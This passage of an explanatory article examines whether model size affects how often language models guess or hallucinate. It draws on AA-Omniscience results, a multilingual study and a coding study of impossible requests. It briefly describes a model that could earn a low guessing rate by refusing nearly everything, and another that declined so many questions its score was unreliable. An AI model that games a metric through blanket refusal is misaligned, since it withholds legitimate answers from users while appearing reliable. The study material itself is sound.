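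Jackson and colleagues reported at the launch that Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its guessing rate was only 51%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, also beat models of similar or larger size. These comparisons mix developers, training data and release dates, so they cannot isolate the effect of size. But if size strongly determined how often models guess, some pattern should be visible across so many models.

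As of early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest guessing rate, 1%, on the results page that Jackson and colleagues maintained for the original test. It was one of the smallest models, with about a billion parameters. The next lowest rates were 12% and 13%, for models with 3 billion and 39 billion parameters, judging by their names.

A model can score a rate as low as 1% by refusing to answer, since a program that never answered would score 0%. MiniCPM5-1B cannot have attempted many more questions than it got at least partly right, and a model of its size is unlikely to have known many answers to such a difficult test, so it probably came close to refusing nearly everything. Jackson and colleagues thought this strategy was rare in practice, and at launch even the most cautious model had attempted 42% of the questions.

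On version 1.1, released the following month, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, at 4%. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon next at 11%, then Command A+ at 14%. None of the three September leaders is in this top three, but they may not have been among the 86 models tested when the new version launched, so their absence isn't evidence that they got worse. Low guessing rates are evidently possible for both a tiny model and one of the most capable ones.

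#### Two current models

The identity shows how differently two leading models arrive at their scores. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54 and a guessing rate of 11%. The net score is accuracy minus the overall error rate, so

*A* − 0.11(1 − *A*) = 0.54,

which gives *A* = 0.65 / 1.11, or 59%. For Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum reasoning setting, the published figures are an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. Its overall error rate is therefore 68 − 46 = 22%, and its guessing rate is 0.22 / 0.32, or 69%.

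| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59% | 68% |
| Guessing rate | 11% | 69% |
| Overall error rate | 5% | 22% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Claude answers more questions correctly than Gemini but gives nearly five times as many wrong answers. To match Gemini's error rate without guessing less, Claude would need an accuracy of about 93%. With its current knowledge, it could match that rate by cutting its guessing rate to 14%. Guessing less looks much easier, but Claude would probably lose some correct answers by abstaining more. Neither model appears in the size plots, which include only open-weight models, so this comparison is evidence about guessing, not size.

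Knowing more answers can still lower the error rate substantially. In November 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a guessing rate of 81%, which implies an error rate of 49%. In September 2026, on the original test, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, which implies an error rate of 24% and a guessing rate of 73%. With GPT-5's guessing rate, its error rate would have been 27%. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing more answers, though it is unclear how much of that knowledge came from model size.

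### Do the questions stay equally hard?

Test designers often make a test harder as models improve, as Artificial Analysis did with version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience.

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and 150 incorrectly, and abstains on 150. The test's designers then remove 400 easy questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 50% and its overall error rate rises from 15% to 25%, although its answers to the remaining questions are the same. Its guessing rate stays at 50% because that rate counts only the questions it didn't answer correctly. For a strong model, the guessing rate is therefore easier to compare across versions of the test than the overall error rate. A weaker model would have missed some of the easy questions, so removing them could also change its guessing rate.

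Claude Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46 with the new version of the test, while most models' scores fell. Removing easy questions is unlikely to explain the rise, but correcting and adding questions might. A comparison of two model sizes should use the same version of the test, preferably with questions chosen without reference to either model.

Outside tests, people may also bring harder questions to a chatbot once they find that it handles easy ones well, so its error rate in daily use could stay the same even as the model improves. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions will remain unanswerable for a model of any size.

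### Differences between languages and model families

Even with a fixed set of questions, the effect of size varies. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* tested 11 models from six families on 51,133 questions in 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and a detector marked the hallucinated tokens in each answer. If the detector marked *H* of an answer set's *N* tokens, the estimated hallucination rate is

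*PH* / (*RN*),

where *P* is the detector's precision and *R* its recall in that language. For example, if a detector marks 10% of tokens, 60% of its marks are right and it finds 75% of hallucinated tokens, the estimate is 8%.

The models' average hallucination rates were between 7% and 12%. Overall, models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters hallucinated more than those with 7 to 9 billion, with exceptions in the Gemma and EuroLLM families. Both Gemma models had lower rates than any of the others, so model family could matter more than size.

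Larger models had a greater advantage in long answers and in model families that support many languages. A small model that has to cover 35 languages may have less capacity left for facts, which would fit Hron and colleagues' finding that more material raises the error rate of a model of fixed size. However, hallucination rates did not depend on how much text exists in a language. The estimate was under 6% for Sindhi, which has about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and almost 17% for Hebrew.

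The study used the same precision and recall for every model in a given language, so the formula would not correct for a detector that missed more of one model's errors than another's. For most languages, it estimated precision and recall only from errors that GPT-4 had deliberately inserted, which may differ from natural ones. The range of model sizes is narrow, so the results provide little evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

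### Impossible programming requests

A coding study covers a much wider range of model sizes and largely separates guessing from accuracy. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 flawed programming requests, most of them impossible to fulfil. Some were logically or mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a software package or feature that does not exist. The study counted a model as hallucinating if it wrote the code anyway.

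The models hallucinated on 54% of the requests and refused 31%. Most of the other responses were sensible answers to requests with a fixable flaw, such as a misspelled package name. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 similar requests that were possible, so avoiding unnecessary refusals does not by itself explain why they did not refuse more often. The table gives the hallucination rate by model size.

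| Parameters | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent packages and features | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The columns plausibly differ because computer science textbooks explain many of the theoretical limits, so a model that has learned more can recognise a request that breaks them instead of guessing. To recognise that a package does not exist, a model would need something close to a complete list of the ones that do. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study at 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. For one of them, an invented package called "dotenv-vault-lite", it supplied installation instructions, options and a security tip.

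The larger models are also newer. The four smallest date from 2023 or 2024 and the five largest from 2025 or 2026, so some of the improvement may come from better training. Dasu and colleagues consider the two gpt-oss models their cleanest comparison because they share a training recipe. The 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions both hallucinated on 46% of requests. But these models use only some of their parameters for each token, about 3.6 billion in the smaller one and 5.1 billion in the larger. If the number in use matters more than the total, the comparison covers a smaller difference in size.

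Another pair of models from the same study gives the opposite result. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder hallucinated on 69% of the requests, and the 32-billion-parameter version on 37%. Both versions date from 2024 and use all their parameters for each token. This pair is the better evidence that size can reduce guessing on some requests, though the gpt-oss pair shows that it does not always do so.

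Hallucination rates also varied with the wording of the request. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests for an example for "internal docs" and on 43% of requests from someone learning the language. Each request had only one wording, so these groups contained different tasks, but the wordings ranked in the same order after the researchers controlled for request type. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for differences between models.

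Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. The researchers re-examined every disagreement before finalizing those labels, which may have raised the agreement rate slightly. This could not explain a difference as large as the one between the two Qwen models.

### Post-training, reasoning effort and search

Larger models often differ from smaller ones in more than size, so differences in their hallucination rates may have other causes. Post-training is probably the most important. Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same pre-training and found that post-training can increase guessing. Li and colleagues show that it can also reduce hallucination. They fine-tuned copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of example instructions. The model hallucinated in 64% of its answers to general-knowledge questions after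 training on one standard set, and in 43% after training on a larger mixture from which they had removed the easiest and hardest instructions.

That 21-point fall far exceeds the 1 to 2 points that separated the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on general knowledge. Part of the fall may come from shorter answers or fewer claims, since the share of false claims fell by less, from 31% to 24%. Even so, changing the instructions made a bigger difference than nearly doubling the model size. Claude 2 also had a low rate on general knowledge, but it declined so many questions that Li and colleagues marked the figure as unreliable.

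Many recent models also have settings that control how much they reason before answering. Moving between the highest settings makes little difference to factual recall. On version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% at its maximum setting and 67% at the one below. On the original version, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at the "high" setting and 43 at the higher "xhigh" setting. Longer reasoning may help a model combine facts or notice a contradiction, but it cannot supply a date the model never learned. These figures do not cover models answering without any reasoning.

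Reasoning did not reliably prevent guessing in the coding study. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, hallucinated on 68% of requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder, a model of the same size that does not reason first. The two had different post-training, so reasoning may not be the cause of the higher rate. MiniMax-M3, another reasoning model, had the lowest rate at 23%, but on 28 of its 361 prompts it used its entire output limit on reasoning and gave no answer. When the researchers raised the limit eightfold, it finished 23 of the 28.

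Search changes the comparison more fundamentally, because a small model can look up facts it could not store. Hron and colleagues suggest that retrieval may reduce hallucination more efficiently than a much larger model would, and in HalluHard, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate. A closed-book result such as AA-Omniscience's is therefore weak evidence of how two models compare when both can search. That comparison depends on whether each model searches when it should and reads the results correctly.

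Search is especially simple in programming, where a tool can check whether a package name appears in the official registry. Dasu and colleagues recommend this check for models of every size. It would have caught "dotenv-vault-lite", but it can't catch a real package recommended for the wrong purpose. For example, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended "pywfm" for reading oscilloscope files, but the package with that name has nothing to do with oscilloscopes.
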